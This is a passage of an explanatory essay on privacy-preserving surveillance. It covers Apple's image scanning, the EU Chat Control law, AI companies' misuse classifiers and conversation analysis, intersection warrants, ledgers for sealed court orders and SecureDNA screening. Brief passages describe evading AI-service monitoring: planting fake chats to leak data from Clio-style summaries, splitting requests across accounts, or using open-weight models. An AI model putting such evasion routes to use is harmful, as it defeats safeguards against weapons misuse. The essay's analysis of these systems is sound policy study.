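Apple answered that no single government could choose the list. A hash would be added only if child safety organizations in at least two countries had each submitted it. Every phone in the world would get the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint so that users could check theirs. In 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, defended client-side scanning more broadly. They argued that it could be safe in many cases, and that critics were judging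 the whole category when the risks depend on the particular design and crime. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that maintains a list of abuse images, still defends matching known images as effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

Kulshrestha and Mayer went on to work on the problem they had pointed out. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Sarah Scheffler and the two of them describe three additions to a system like Apple's:

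- **Proof of approval.** Several outside groups sign the list, and each phone checks that enough of them have signed it, without seeing what is on it.
- **Proof of absence.** The company proves that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous protest photo, is not on the list.
- **Delayed notice.** Users eventually find out if the system wrongly revealed any of their pictures.

These measures answer much of the complaint that nobody can check the list. They don't help if a government can force the groups to sign, and people can request proof that a picture isn't on the list only if they think to ask about that picture. Still, a reviewer can check an image by looking at whether it shows child abuse, whereas nobody can check a classifier meant to detect plots by looking at its weights.

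### The European scanning law

While Apple was backing away from scanning, the European Union was considering making it compulsory. In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse material that opponents call "Chat Control". The proposal would have let authorities order a messaging service to detect abuse, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. Since a company can't read such messages on its servers, it would in practice have had to scan them on people's phones.

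The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to a new EU law. Both rejected the Commission's approach, for different reasons. In 2023, members of Parliament decided that only a court should be able to order detection, as a last resort and against people reasonably suspected of a link to child abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. EDRi's *EU Parliament committee rejects mass scanning of private and encrypted communications* notes that their text also put the hash lists under judicial oversight.

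The governments took two more years to agree on a position. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes how Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning in 2025 and gave up that autumn after several countries, including Germany, objected. The position the Council adopted on November 26, 2025, has no detection orders. It would require companies to assess the risk of abuse on their services and would permanently allow voluntary scanning.

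| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies scan? | Yes, if an authority orders it | Yes, if a court orders it | No, but they may |
| Whose messages? | Any user of the service | Suspects and groups linked to abuse | Any user of the service |
| End-to-end encrypted messages? | Included | Excluded | No duty to scan them |

Since December 2020, European rules on the confidentiality of communications have covered messaging apps, so companies need a legal exception to scan messages voluntarily. A temporary exception from 2021 let them continue. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, and it lapsed on April 3.

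The governments tried again in the summer. On July 9 the new exception survived even though members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members did amend the exception, and the Council approved the amended version two weeks later. It runs until April 3, 2028.

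Their amendment excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, which checks a message just before the phone encrypts it. The rest of the text, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), comes close to requiring scanners to work like sniffer dogs. Software that scans written messages must detect only patterns that point to possible abuse, and must be unable to work out what the messages are about. A person has to confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Companies must also publish their error rates. None of these rules requires cryptographic proof that the software works as the law says, so users depend on regulators to check.

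The talks on a permanent law stalled over who should be searched. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* summarizes a leaked German diplomatic cable from November 2026, which shows that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would allow searches only for known images, among specific users, and with prior approval. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. Then Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could allow client-side scanning.

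The negotiators met on December 8 for their seventh round, according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*, and failed to agree. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* (2026) that the Parliament had offered to leave the temporary exception unchanged until 2028 and pass the parts that nobody disputed, but the governments refused. Eurochild, a network of children's rights groups, had complained in 2025 that years of disagreement had let protection fall behind the growth of online abuse.

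No EU law currently forces a company to scan private messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, do it voluntarily. The exception that allows this doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted chats.

Better cryptography could reassure people who fear that scanning will weaken encryption or expose innocent messages. But the Parliament's central demand is that nobody should be searched without prior suspicion, and even a perfectly private search of everyone would break that rule. So would a search for unknown plotters, because its purpose is to find people whom nobody suspects yet. Legislators might decide differently if they were trying to prevent millions of deaths, although protecting children is already one of the strongest arguments a government can make for surveillance.

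### What AI companies look for

Companies that run AI chatbots do search for people who want help with weapons of mass destruction. Their technical task is easier than Apple's was because the model runs on their own servers and has to read a message to answer it, so they don't need to put a scanner on anyone's phone.

Since May 2025 Anthropic has protected its most capable models with classifiers that screen for dangerous questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developers write rules for what is forbidden and what is harmless, a language model turns the rules into many example conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on these. The examples partly make up for the lack of real plots to train on, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether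 they are dangerous.

In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that a newer version of their classifiers refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. On a service with a billion messages a day, that would be 500,000 refusals, nearly all of them presumably mistakes. Such a mistake usually leaves someone without an answer about virology, whereas a false alarm in the scheme of Bowditch and colleagues gives the police grounds to read someone's messages. A system that only declines to help can therefore tolerate many more false alarms.

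Companies also analyze conversations in bulk. Anthropic does this with Clio, which *Clio* (2024) presents as a way to learn how people use an AI assistant without anyone reading their chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main stages. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards the small ones, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. A model then summarizes each remaining cluster, and another model grades the summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

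OpenAI did something similar for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Programs sorted the messages by topic, and the researchers never read them. To compare usage with people's jobs, the researchers worked in a sealed database that gave out results only for groups of at least 100 users.

These methods protect output privacy informally, without the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from summaries like Clio's. A minimum cluster size might not prevent leaks. If the minimum is 50, an attacker who knows that someone has asked about a rare illness could send 49 fake chats about the same illness. Together with the real chat, these would form a cluster just large enough to keep, and its summary might include a detail that came only from the real chat.

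Even if it worked perfectly, this kind of analysis would be a poor way to find a lone killer, because the rule that protects people with unusual problems would also discard the killer's plan. It is better at exposing groups. Anthropic reported that Clio had revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. To act on such a discovery, the company has to trace the cluster back to particular accounts, so its safety team needs a less private version of the tool than its researchers do.

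### When a company calls the police

After a classifier raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether a person should read the conversation and whether to tell the police. OpenAI published its rules in August 2025, on the day the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine, a teenager, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. When OpenAI's systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation. The team can close the account, and can tell the police if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it would not report people who were at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

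In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account because of conversations about violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. The account belonged to the alleged shooter in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in which eight people died. Afterwards, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and set up a direct contact with the national police, and that it would have reported the account under the new rules.

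In this case the automated system found an apparently dangerous person months in advance. The failure came afterwards, when people had to judge whether violent talk was a plan. A looser standard would have led to a report, but it would also mean reporting many more people who are writing fiction or venting anger. The public seldom hears about these people, which adds to the pressure for a looser standard.

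Users also have to worry about which records a company keeps, since it can hand over only what it has kept and can read. In 2025 Anthropic's policy let it keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. From May to September of that year, an American court order required OpenAI to preserve even the chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright suit by the *New York Times*.

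### Sealed AI services

Some companies are therefore building AI services that let people use a model without the company being able to read their conversations, often called private inference. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and WhatsApp and Google announced similar systems in 2025. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, has launched a private chatbot called Confer. All of these run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip, because homomorphic encryption is much too slow for a large model. Apple's system also deletes the data once it has sent the answer.

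A service like this can still refuse dangerous requests, because the classifier can run inside the sealed area next to the model. Monitoring that relies on human review or stored conversations is harder to keep. Employees can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the user was writing a novel, or notice that 20 accounts are each asking for one part of the same recipe. When the developers discover a new kind of attack, they can't search past conversations to see who has already used it, and they have fewer real examples with which to improve the classifier.

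In November 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a compromise. It would encrypt ChatGPT conversations so that nobody but the user could read them, not even OpenAI. Automated systems would still look for danger, and a small team of reviewers would see only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. This is very close to what Garfinkel described in 2018.

For that to work, the sealed program must be able to release some conversations, and users need a reason to believe it releases only the dangerous ones. The chip can prove which program is running, but not what a classifier with billions of weights will flag, and publishing the weights would help attackers evade it. A company could have outside auditors test the classifier in secret and sign the approved version, much as Scheffler and colleagues proposed for lists of images. It could also publish how many conversations the system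 releases each month, so that outsiders could see a sudden jump.

A sealed program could also keep some memory, such as an encrypted risk score for each account, and release a conversation only when the score passes a limit, just as Apple's vouchers would have opened only after 30 matches. Someone planning a massacre could still spread their questions over several accounts, or run a model with public weights on their own computer, where no company can monitor it.

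## Can police search records, and prove they obeyed the law, without exposing everyone?

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men, nicknamed the High Country Bandits, who were robbing rural banks. The security videos didn't show their faces, but a witness had seen one of them using a cell phone during a robbery. The FBI asked phone companies for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular cell tower during a particular period. According to *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020), the dumps for four robberies contained 150,000 numbers. Only two of those numbers appeared near all four robberies, and they belonged to the robbers.

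This search rule is much simpler than a classifier that looks for plotters. It lists a few places and times, so a judge can read it and see which records it will match. But to identify two robbers, the FBI collected the whereabouts of almost 150,000 other people, and nobody outside the agency knows whether it kept their numbers or passed them on.

### Intersection warrants

*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a search that would have given the FBI only the matching numbers. It is a form of private set intersection that works only if several government agencies take part. The tests used three agencies, which could come from the three branches of government.

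1. The phone companies encrypt every number on every tower's list with the public keys of all three agencies. This encryption is random, so two records of the same phone look unrelated.
2. The first agency removes its own layer of encryption from every record and adds a temporary layer of a different kind, which has no randomness.
3. The second and third agencies do the same. Only the temporary layers are left, so two records of the same phone are now identical.
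4. The agencies compare the lists and count the records that appear on all of them.
5. If the count is reasonable, they remove the temporary layers from the matching records and read those numbers. If it is far too high, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read anything.

Each agency adds its temporary layer by raising the hidden number to a secret power. Suppose a robber's phone number is 8, all arithmetic is modulo 23, and the agencies' powers are 3, 5 and 2. Applying the powers in turn changes the 8 to 6, then 2, then 4. Every record of that phone ends up as 4, whichever tower it came from, while a bystander's number, 9, ends up as 13. The agencies decrypt only the match. They apply the powers that undo their own, which are 4, 9 and 6, and the 4 turns back into 8.

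The first version took just under two hours to process 150,000 records. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, cut that to 10.5 minutes with better hardware and parallel processing. A robbery investigation usually takes days, so even the slower version would have been fast enough.

The bystanders' privacy depends on at least one of the three agencies refusing to cheat, because together they could decrypt everything. It also depends on the warrant, because the protocol would find people who attended three protests as easily as people who were near three robberies.

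Even a search that follows the rules can turn up innocent people. Suppose a region has a million phones and each tower's list contains 50,000 of them, or one in 20. If people moved independently, about 125 phones would be on three lists by chance, and about six would be on four. Commuters and delivery drivers make such matches more likely. The method works best when the crimes happened far apart, in places that few people visit.

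### Does encryption make the search legal?

American courts have become less tolerant of this kind of search. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a "geofence" warrant that had required Google to identify phones near a robbed credit union. The court held that obtaining even two hours of someone's location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the justices left open whether any such warrant could be valid.

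Five weeks later Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, ruled that no warrant for a tower dump can be valid. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) describes the case. The government was investigating a series of gang crimes. After a magistrate judge rejected its first request, it asked only for phones that had connected to two or more of the towers, which is very close to an intersection warrant without the encryption. Reeves acknowledged that comparing towers is "uniquely effective" when the same people have committed several crimes. But the phone companies would still have to search everyone's records to find the overlap, and he wrote that "[p]ost facto narrowing cannot justify an unparticularized search".

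On that reasoning, encryption wouldn't help much. Segal and colleagues' protocol limits what the police see, but Reeves objected to how many people the search covers. He also wanted probable cause for each phone in the dump, and nobody can show that for a phone whose owner they haven't identified.

His decision doesn't bind other courts, and a federal appeals court accepted tower dumps in 2021. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, is now considering *United States v. Spurlock*. Court Watch's *Judge Rules Blanket Search of Cell Tower Data Unconstitutional* covers the lower court's ruling. *We're Asking the Ninth Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional* (Crocker, 2026) describes a brief that two civil liberties groups filed in November, asking the judges to rule out such warrants altogether. If the court agrees, a privacy-preserving version, which no one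 has tried yet, might also be illegal.

### Following a suspect's contacts

Police also look for accomplices through contact chaining, which means examining whom a suspect has called and whom those people have called. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search reaches about 900 people in two steps and 27,000 in three, nearly all of them innocent.

In the 2016 design of Segal and colleagues, the warrant has to state the suspect's number, the maximum number of steps, and a limit on how many contacts a phone may have before the search stops at it. Without the contact limit, a two-step search on a suspect who had ordered a pizza would return everyone else who had called the pizzeria. If the limit were 100 contacts, the pizzeria's number would still be in the results, but the search wouldn't continue to its customers.

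The agencies send the suspect's number, encrypted, to the phone company that serves it. The company decrypts the number, looks up its contacts, and encrypts each contact's number so that only that contact's own phone company can read it. It sends these encrypted numbers to the agencies, which forward each one to the right company, and that company repeats the process. For every phone it looks up, a company also gives the agencies a copy of the number encrypted with all the agencies' keys. The agencies end up with a set of encrypted numbers that none of them can read alone.

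They can then use the set in an intersection search. For example, they could look for phones that were within three steps of a known bomber and also near the bombing site. They would decrypt only the entries that appear on both lists.

Segal and colleagues tested the search on data from Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, divided among four simulated phone companies. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took 110 seconds, and one that returned 149,535 took a little over ten minutes. The phone companies used an average of 58 milliseconds of processor time per number, or about 2.4 hours for the larger search. Without encryption, no search took more than ten seconds of processor time, so encryption multiplied the computation by several hundred. But the computation grows with the number of people the search reaches, not the population, so a search in a large country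 need not require more computation.

The design still leaks some information. The agencies learn how many steps each encrypted number is from the suspect. The phone companies learn the suspect's number and which of their customers the search reached, but not which of those customers the agencies go on to identify. The design also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. A rogue agency that altered the data could make an innocent person look like a suspect's associate. Segal and colleagues thought zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this, but left that for later work. They also suggested using elliptic curves to speed up the search, but this looks less attractive since the American agencies' warning in December.

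Private contact chaining hides innocent people from the agencies, but the results of a search can still expose them. Suppose the police find a second smuggler only because an innocent barber knows both. When the police announce the arrest, anyone who understands the method might work out who the barber knows.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), by Michael Kearns and colleagues, addresses this problem with an algorithm that starts with known targets in a social network and repeatedly looks for people close to them, such as those linked to them by many short chains of friends. The algorithm adds random noise to these measures of closeness before deciding whom to examine next. Changing one innocent person's friendships would therefore hardly change the probability that the algorithm produces any particular list of targets, so someone who sees the list can learn very little about that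 person's friends.

Kearns and colleagues adapted differential privacy so that it protects only people who aren't targets. In their experiments on real social networks, the algorithm found almost as many targets as a version without added noise. But investigators still have to examine each candidate to find out whether they are a target, so the guarantee covers only what outsiders can infer from the results, not what investigators see during the search.

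Intersection and chaining require the police to already have a suspect, or several events that the same person attended. Someone planning a first attack alone provides neither. The closest equivalent would be to intersect lists of people who had bought different ingredients for a weapon, which would work only if the state knew the ingredients and few people had an innocent reason to buy them all.

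### A tax trial in Estonia

Governments have also considered using this kind of search to detect tax fraud. Companies in the European Union can reclaim the value-added tax they pay on purchases, so a dishonest company can profit by inventing purchases. If one company reports selling €10,000 of goods to another, and the second claims to have bought €15,000, the tax office needs to know about the mismatch but not about either company's other customers.

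In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described a protocol from 2015 that finds such mismatches without collecting readable records, and said he believed the Estonian government had used it. The protocol seems to have been used only in a trial. Estonia's president vetoed a law that would have made companies report their invoices, partly because it threatened business confidentiality. Cybernetica, the company that later built the driving-distance tracker, made a prototype based on secure multiparty computation, which the tax board evaluated. Parliament then passed a revised law, and since late 2014 Estonian companies have reported their larger invoices to the tax board in readable form.

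### Auditing secret orders

Narrowing a search does not protect people if an official can run it without permission. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to wiretap a love interest. Outsiders are unlikely to notice such abuse, because American courts usually seal surveillance orders and forbid companies to tell the people affected. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a judge who handled such requests, observed that courts often forget about them.

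Smith proposed attaching a public cover sheet with basic facts to each sealed order. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, developed a cryptographic version of this idea. It uses a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and add to but nobody can edit. Suppose a judge lets the police obtain the emails of someone called Sam:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with the date on which the seal expires. The public can see that an order exists but not what it says.
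2. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it names the same email account as the judge's order. They send the readable request to Sam's email company.
3. The company checks the order and the ledger. It sends the emails, then posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that the order covered it.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the commitment. The court can't substitute a more respectable order, because it wouldn't match.

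The forged orders in Brooklyn would have failed at the second step, because no judge had posted a matching commitment.

Linking a request to a particular order could reveal too much, such as which judge approved it. The police can instead prove that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which. Courts can also publish national totals, such as how many orders they issued for Google's data. Each judge splits their figure into 12 shares and sends one to each of the 12 regional appeals courts, whose computers calculate the total by secure multiparty computation. The individual figures stay secret unless all 12 courts collude.

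| Task | Measured cost |
| --- | --- |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to about two minutes |
| Checking a proof | A few milliseconds, or a third of a second if it hides the order among 1,000 |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| File needed to make proofs | Hundreds of megabytes |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |

Frankle and colleagues ran the totals on a single computer with made-up figures, and timed only the appeals courts' part. Answering more complicated questions, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, which is fast enough for a report that comes out once or twice a year. The proofs need a trusted setup, which they would assign to several institutions from different branches of government, so that a forger would have to corrupt all of them.

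The proofs that Frankle and colleagues built show only that two commitments contain the same thing, such as the same email address. Showing that a company sent nothing beyond what an order allowed would take a more elaborate proof. And if the police and a company both keep a request off the ledger, the public has nothing to check. The researchers expect judges to catch this by asking for the ledger entries when the data is used as evidence in a trial. That works for ordinary crimes, but an intelligence agency may never bring its data to court.

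An earlier design by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh would let investigators get data only with legal authorization. Another, by Adam Bates and colleagues, would give courts an encrypted copy of everything the police record in a wiretap, so that auditors could later compare it with the police's own account.

In later work, Kroll applied zero-knowledge proofs to decisions made by software. Suppose an airport uses a secret formula to choose passengers for extra searches. The airport can prove to each passenger that it used the approved formula. It can also prove certain general facts about the formula, such as that changing a passenger's religion never changes the result. Passengers would know that everyone faced the same rule, without learning how to get around it.

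In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park consider a harder case, in which the law itself is secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves American national security surveillance, meets in secret and has issued secret rulings on what the law permits. In their scheme, officials use short zero-knowledge proofs to show that their recorded actions are consistent with rulings the public can't read. Goldwasser and Park note that the scheme could run on Ethereum, so the government wouldn't control the record. The scheme might also help the court, which has complained that it can't independently check whether agencies obey it.

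But an agency can obey a secret ruling that the public would reject. Starting in 2006, the court allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, on the theory that all of them were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The agency could have proved that the collection itself was authorized without citizens learning that it was happening. They would have learned much more if the number of people affected had been published.

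### Opening one phone without opening them all

All these designs concern records that a company can read. Police also want access to locked phones and encrypted messages, and governments have repeatedly asked companies to build it in. Most cryptographers object that anyone who steals the key, bribes an official or finds a bug could use the same access. The danger is greatest when one key opens many devices. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed in 2018 that each manufacturer hold a key that lets police unlock its phones. A thief who copied that key could unlock any of that manufacturer's phones they got hold of.

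Charles Wright and Mayank Varia tried to limit the damage by making access expensive. They proposed encryption that police could break by solving a computing puzzle, at a cost of between $1,000 and $1 million per message. Even at the lowest price, reading 20 messages a day from each of 300 million people would cost $6 trillion a day. Reading one suspect's messages for a year at the same rate and price would cost about $7 million. A rich government could still afford to read quite a few people's messages, and outsiders would not know that it had.

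*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a way to make police access to phones laborious and hard to hide. Each phone secretly picks a number of other phones at random, without learning whose they are. To open a suspect's phone, police must have it in their possession and get approval from a group of custodians, such as courts, universities and civil rights organizations, who then reveal which phones it picked. Officers must find enough of those phones in person, and each supplies a signature that helps to unlock the suspect's phone. If police did this often, they would have to ask many people for help, and the public would soon know.

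Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler don't want governments to require such a system, and they accept that any added access makes a device less secure. Their design needs a secure chip in every phone, and a flaw in the chip could let an attacker bypass the strangers. The design also needs institutions that the government can't easily intimidate.

Either design would therefore be a poor fit for the mass scanning discussed earlier. If a scanner flagged 300,000 innocent people, the police would have to unlock 300,000 phones. If unlocking each phone took the help of ten strangers, officers would have to visit three million people. The delay would also matter, because officers might have only hours to stop an attack. Either design would suit a government that expected to open a few hundred phones a year and wanted its citizens to be able to see that it opened no more.

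### Why hardly anyone uses these systems

As far as outsiders can tell, no court or police force routinely uses any of the systems described here. Most of the searches and proofs take minutes, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

The police have little reason to want intersection warrants. An ordinary warrant gives them readable records, which they can keep and search again if a new lead comes up. An intersection warrant would give them a few phone numbers and require the cooperation of two other agencies. Companies generally prefer to comply with orders cheaply, and the people under surveillance can't demand better protection because they don't know they are being watched.

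Courts also have reason to worry about posting commitments, because if a judge in a quiet district posted one, a local gang might guess that the police were watching the gang. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting judges sign as an anonymous member of a larger group, but a cautious court may prefer to publish nothing. A ledger is also of little use until judges, police and companies all post to it, so no single institution gains much by going first. A legislature could require all of them to take part, but Estonia's parliament, which had a working prototype to consider, chose to collect the invoices in the ordinary way.

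Rulings like Reeves's could give the police a reason to change their minds. If courts stop accepting ordinary tower dumps, an encrypted search might be the only kind that investigators could get approved. But companies may stop keeping searchable records before the courts act. Google has already moved its users' location history from its own servers to their phones, so it no longer has a central database for the police to search.

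## Does private screening of DNA orders work?

A state could also leave messages and phone records alone and monitor the materials that a mass killer would need. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for this approach in *Surveil things, not people* (2018). He shares Bostrom's worry that technology may one day let a single person with an ordinary share of resources easily destroy the world. He thinks society would have to change significantly to cope, but he would monitor dangerous objects so that people who never handle them could go unwatched.

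Synthetic DNA suits this approach well. A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code can be very short. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has only 30,000 letters, and a human's is about 100,000 times as long. It is too late to keep the genomes of known viruses secret. Even the smallpox genome is freely available online, according to Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, although the virus survives at only two guarded sites. But a sequence is harmless until someone turns it into DNA, and many laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order.

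A DNA order is also easier to judge than a message. Plotters can agree on a code word for a bomb, but a virus needs working genes, which limits how far anyone can disguise them. A company that recognizes a dangerous order can refuse it without searching anyone's home or reading their mail. The ordered sequence usually reveals nothing about the customer's politics or religion, though it may reveal a trade secret.

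Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, after researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Members of an industry group now screen an estimated 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Baum, Berlips and colleagues in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). The usual method compares each order with known pathogens and has experts review the matches, which is slow and expensive. Sending orders to an outside checker also reveals customers' research, and sharing the checker's list of dangerous sequences may alert attackers to threats that few scientists have noticed.

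### Hiding the order and the list

SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, tries to protect both the orders and the list. Its designers include Adi Shamir, who invented threshold secret sharing, and Ronald Rivest, who also signed *Bugs in our Pockets*, the case against client-side scanning. Software at the DNA manufacturer cuts each order into overlapping pieces, the shortest of them 30 letters long. The list of hazards consists of similar pieces, so the system only has to find out whether the order and the list have any in common. Baum and colleagues explain the protocol by starting with a simple design and repairing its faults:

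1. **Hash both sets.** The manufacturer and the database could hash every piece and compare the results. But DNA has only four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible pieces of that length. A thousand processors that each tried ten billion a second would get through them all in 32 hours, and whoever ran them could then read both the orders and the list.
2. **Add a secret key.** A keyed hash stops outsiders from guessing. But the manufacturer and the database would both need the key, so each could still work out the other's data.
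3. **Give the key to someone else.** A separate key server can scramble the pieces without seeing them, using an oblivious pseudorandom function as in the airline example. It answers only as many requests as DNA manufacturing plausibly needs, so nobody can make guesses in bulk. But anyone who stole the key could guess freely, and if the server broke down, DNA manufacturing would stop everywhere.
4. **Split the key.** Five servers each hold a share, and any three can do the scrambling together. A thief would have to break into three of them, and two can fail without stopping the system. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so the thief would need to steal three before the next change.

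The servers use the key without ever assembling it. Suppose the key is 5, all arithmetic is modulo 23, and a piece has the hash 4. The servers hold the shares 9, 6, 7, 1 and 10. The manufacturer raises 4 to a random power, 3, and sends the result, 18, to the first three servers. Each server multiplies its share by a number that depends on which three are taking part (here 3, −3 and 1) and raises 18 to the resulting power. (Powers repeat every 11 steps, so raising 18 to the power −18 is the same as raising it to the power 4.) The servers return 3, 4 and 6. The manufacturer multiplies these to get 72, which is 3 modulo 23, and raises that to the 4th power to undo the random power. The answer is 12, the same as a single server with the whole key would have produced.

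The manufacturer sends 12 to the database, which holds the hazards in the same scrambled form and reports any match.

| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | The order, and whether any piece matched | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | Roughly how many pieces the manufacturer is checking | The order and the list |
| Database | The order's length, which scrambled entries matched, and possibly that another customer ordered the same piece | The sequences in the order and on the list |
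| Scientist who adds a hazard | That hazard | The orders and, optionally, other scientists' additions |

The cryptography hides a customer's order from the outside checker but not from the manufacturer, which has to see the sequence to make the DNA. A laboratory with its own synthesizer gains more privacy, because nobody outside the laboratory needs to see its sequences.

After each check, the database signs a receipt that gives the time, the number of pieces and the version of the list. A manufacturer could use the receipt to show a court that it had screened an order. The receipt covers only what the manufacturer submitted, a limit it shares with the proofs in the road toll systems.

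The basic guarantees assume that everyone follows the protocol. Baum and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to catch a key server that departs from it, and keeping several copies of the database so that the manufacturer can use the answer most of them give. The guarantees also depend on the scrambling being hard to break. Baum and colleagues name Curve25519, a 255-bit elliptic curve, as one option for the scrambling, and the American agencies' December warning casts doubt on curves of about that size. Breaking the curve would expose orders and hazards to guessing, but the screening would still catch matches.

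### A test on 67 million letters

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The DNA totaled about 67 million letters, of which 6 million stored computer data and the rest were for biological research.

About 96 percent of the sequences matched nothing. Most of the others matched only common laboratory sequences, which the system lets through, or entries that the designers had already identified as harmless and would have left out in normal use. SecureDNA would have flagged just under 1 percent of the total (the paper gives both 0.91 and 0.86 percent). It would have refused 0.41 percent, about 600 sequences, and let the other flagged ones through with a warning to the manufacturer.

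The researchers compared each flagged gene with public databases and labeled it by hand. Every refused gene came from a close relative of the hazard it matched, so none was a random false alarm. Nearly all of those relatives cause disease in people or animals. The stored computer data, which has no biological meaning, set off no alarms.

The designers did this labeling themselves, so an independent check would be useful. Even with no errors in 67 million letters, the true error rate could be as high as one in 22 million, at 95 percent confidence. Baum and colleagues estimate that a very large manufacturer might screen 300 billion letters a year, so the test alone can't rule out as many as 13,000 random errors a year at that scale. Their theoretical estimates suggest that such errors would be far rarer.

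A "false alarm" here means a match with an unrelated, harmless sequence. Most of the 600 refused sequences presumably came from scientists with good reasons for ordering them. Baum and colleagues expect fewer than 100 first refusals a day worldwide, or at most 36,500 a year. If one attacker a year placed a dangerous order, perhaps one refusal in 36,500 would stop an attacker, a much lower rate than the one in 3,000 for the imaginary message classifier.

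SecureDNA can tolerate such odds because a mistaken refusal inconveniences the customer so little. A biosafety officer can issue a laboratory a digital permit for the pathogens it is already approved to study. A researcher presents the permit with the order and confirms their identity, for example with a hardware key that costs $20 to $30. The system then fills the order and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

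There is less evidence on what the system misses. Baum and colleagues describe tests with known hazards and disguised sequences but give no detection rate. SecureDNA's *Manuscripts* summarizes a companion study in which Dana Gretton and colleagues tried about 21,000 alterations at each of nine places in the proteins of a virus that infects only bacteria. They wanted to see which places a screening system could defend reliably. The places it could defend had predictable features, so the team looked for similar places in dangerous pathogens and added predicted variants to the list.

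Baum and colleagues expect AI tools for designing proteins to weaken this defense gradually. Screening programs seem to be keeping up for now. Horvitz (2026) reports in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of four recently updated programs reliably recognized AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that further upgrades improved the other two.

Cost is hardly an obstacle. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen ten billion letters of DNA a year, or 80 cents per million. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware for the key servers and database would be enough to screen all the DNA synthesized worldwide over the next five years. Checking a typical order takes less time than loading most manufacturers' web pages. SecureDNA is much cheaper than scanning messages with a language model because it only looks up exact matches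 and doesn't have to interpret anything.

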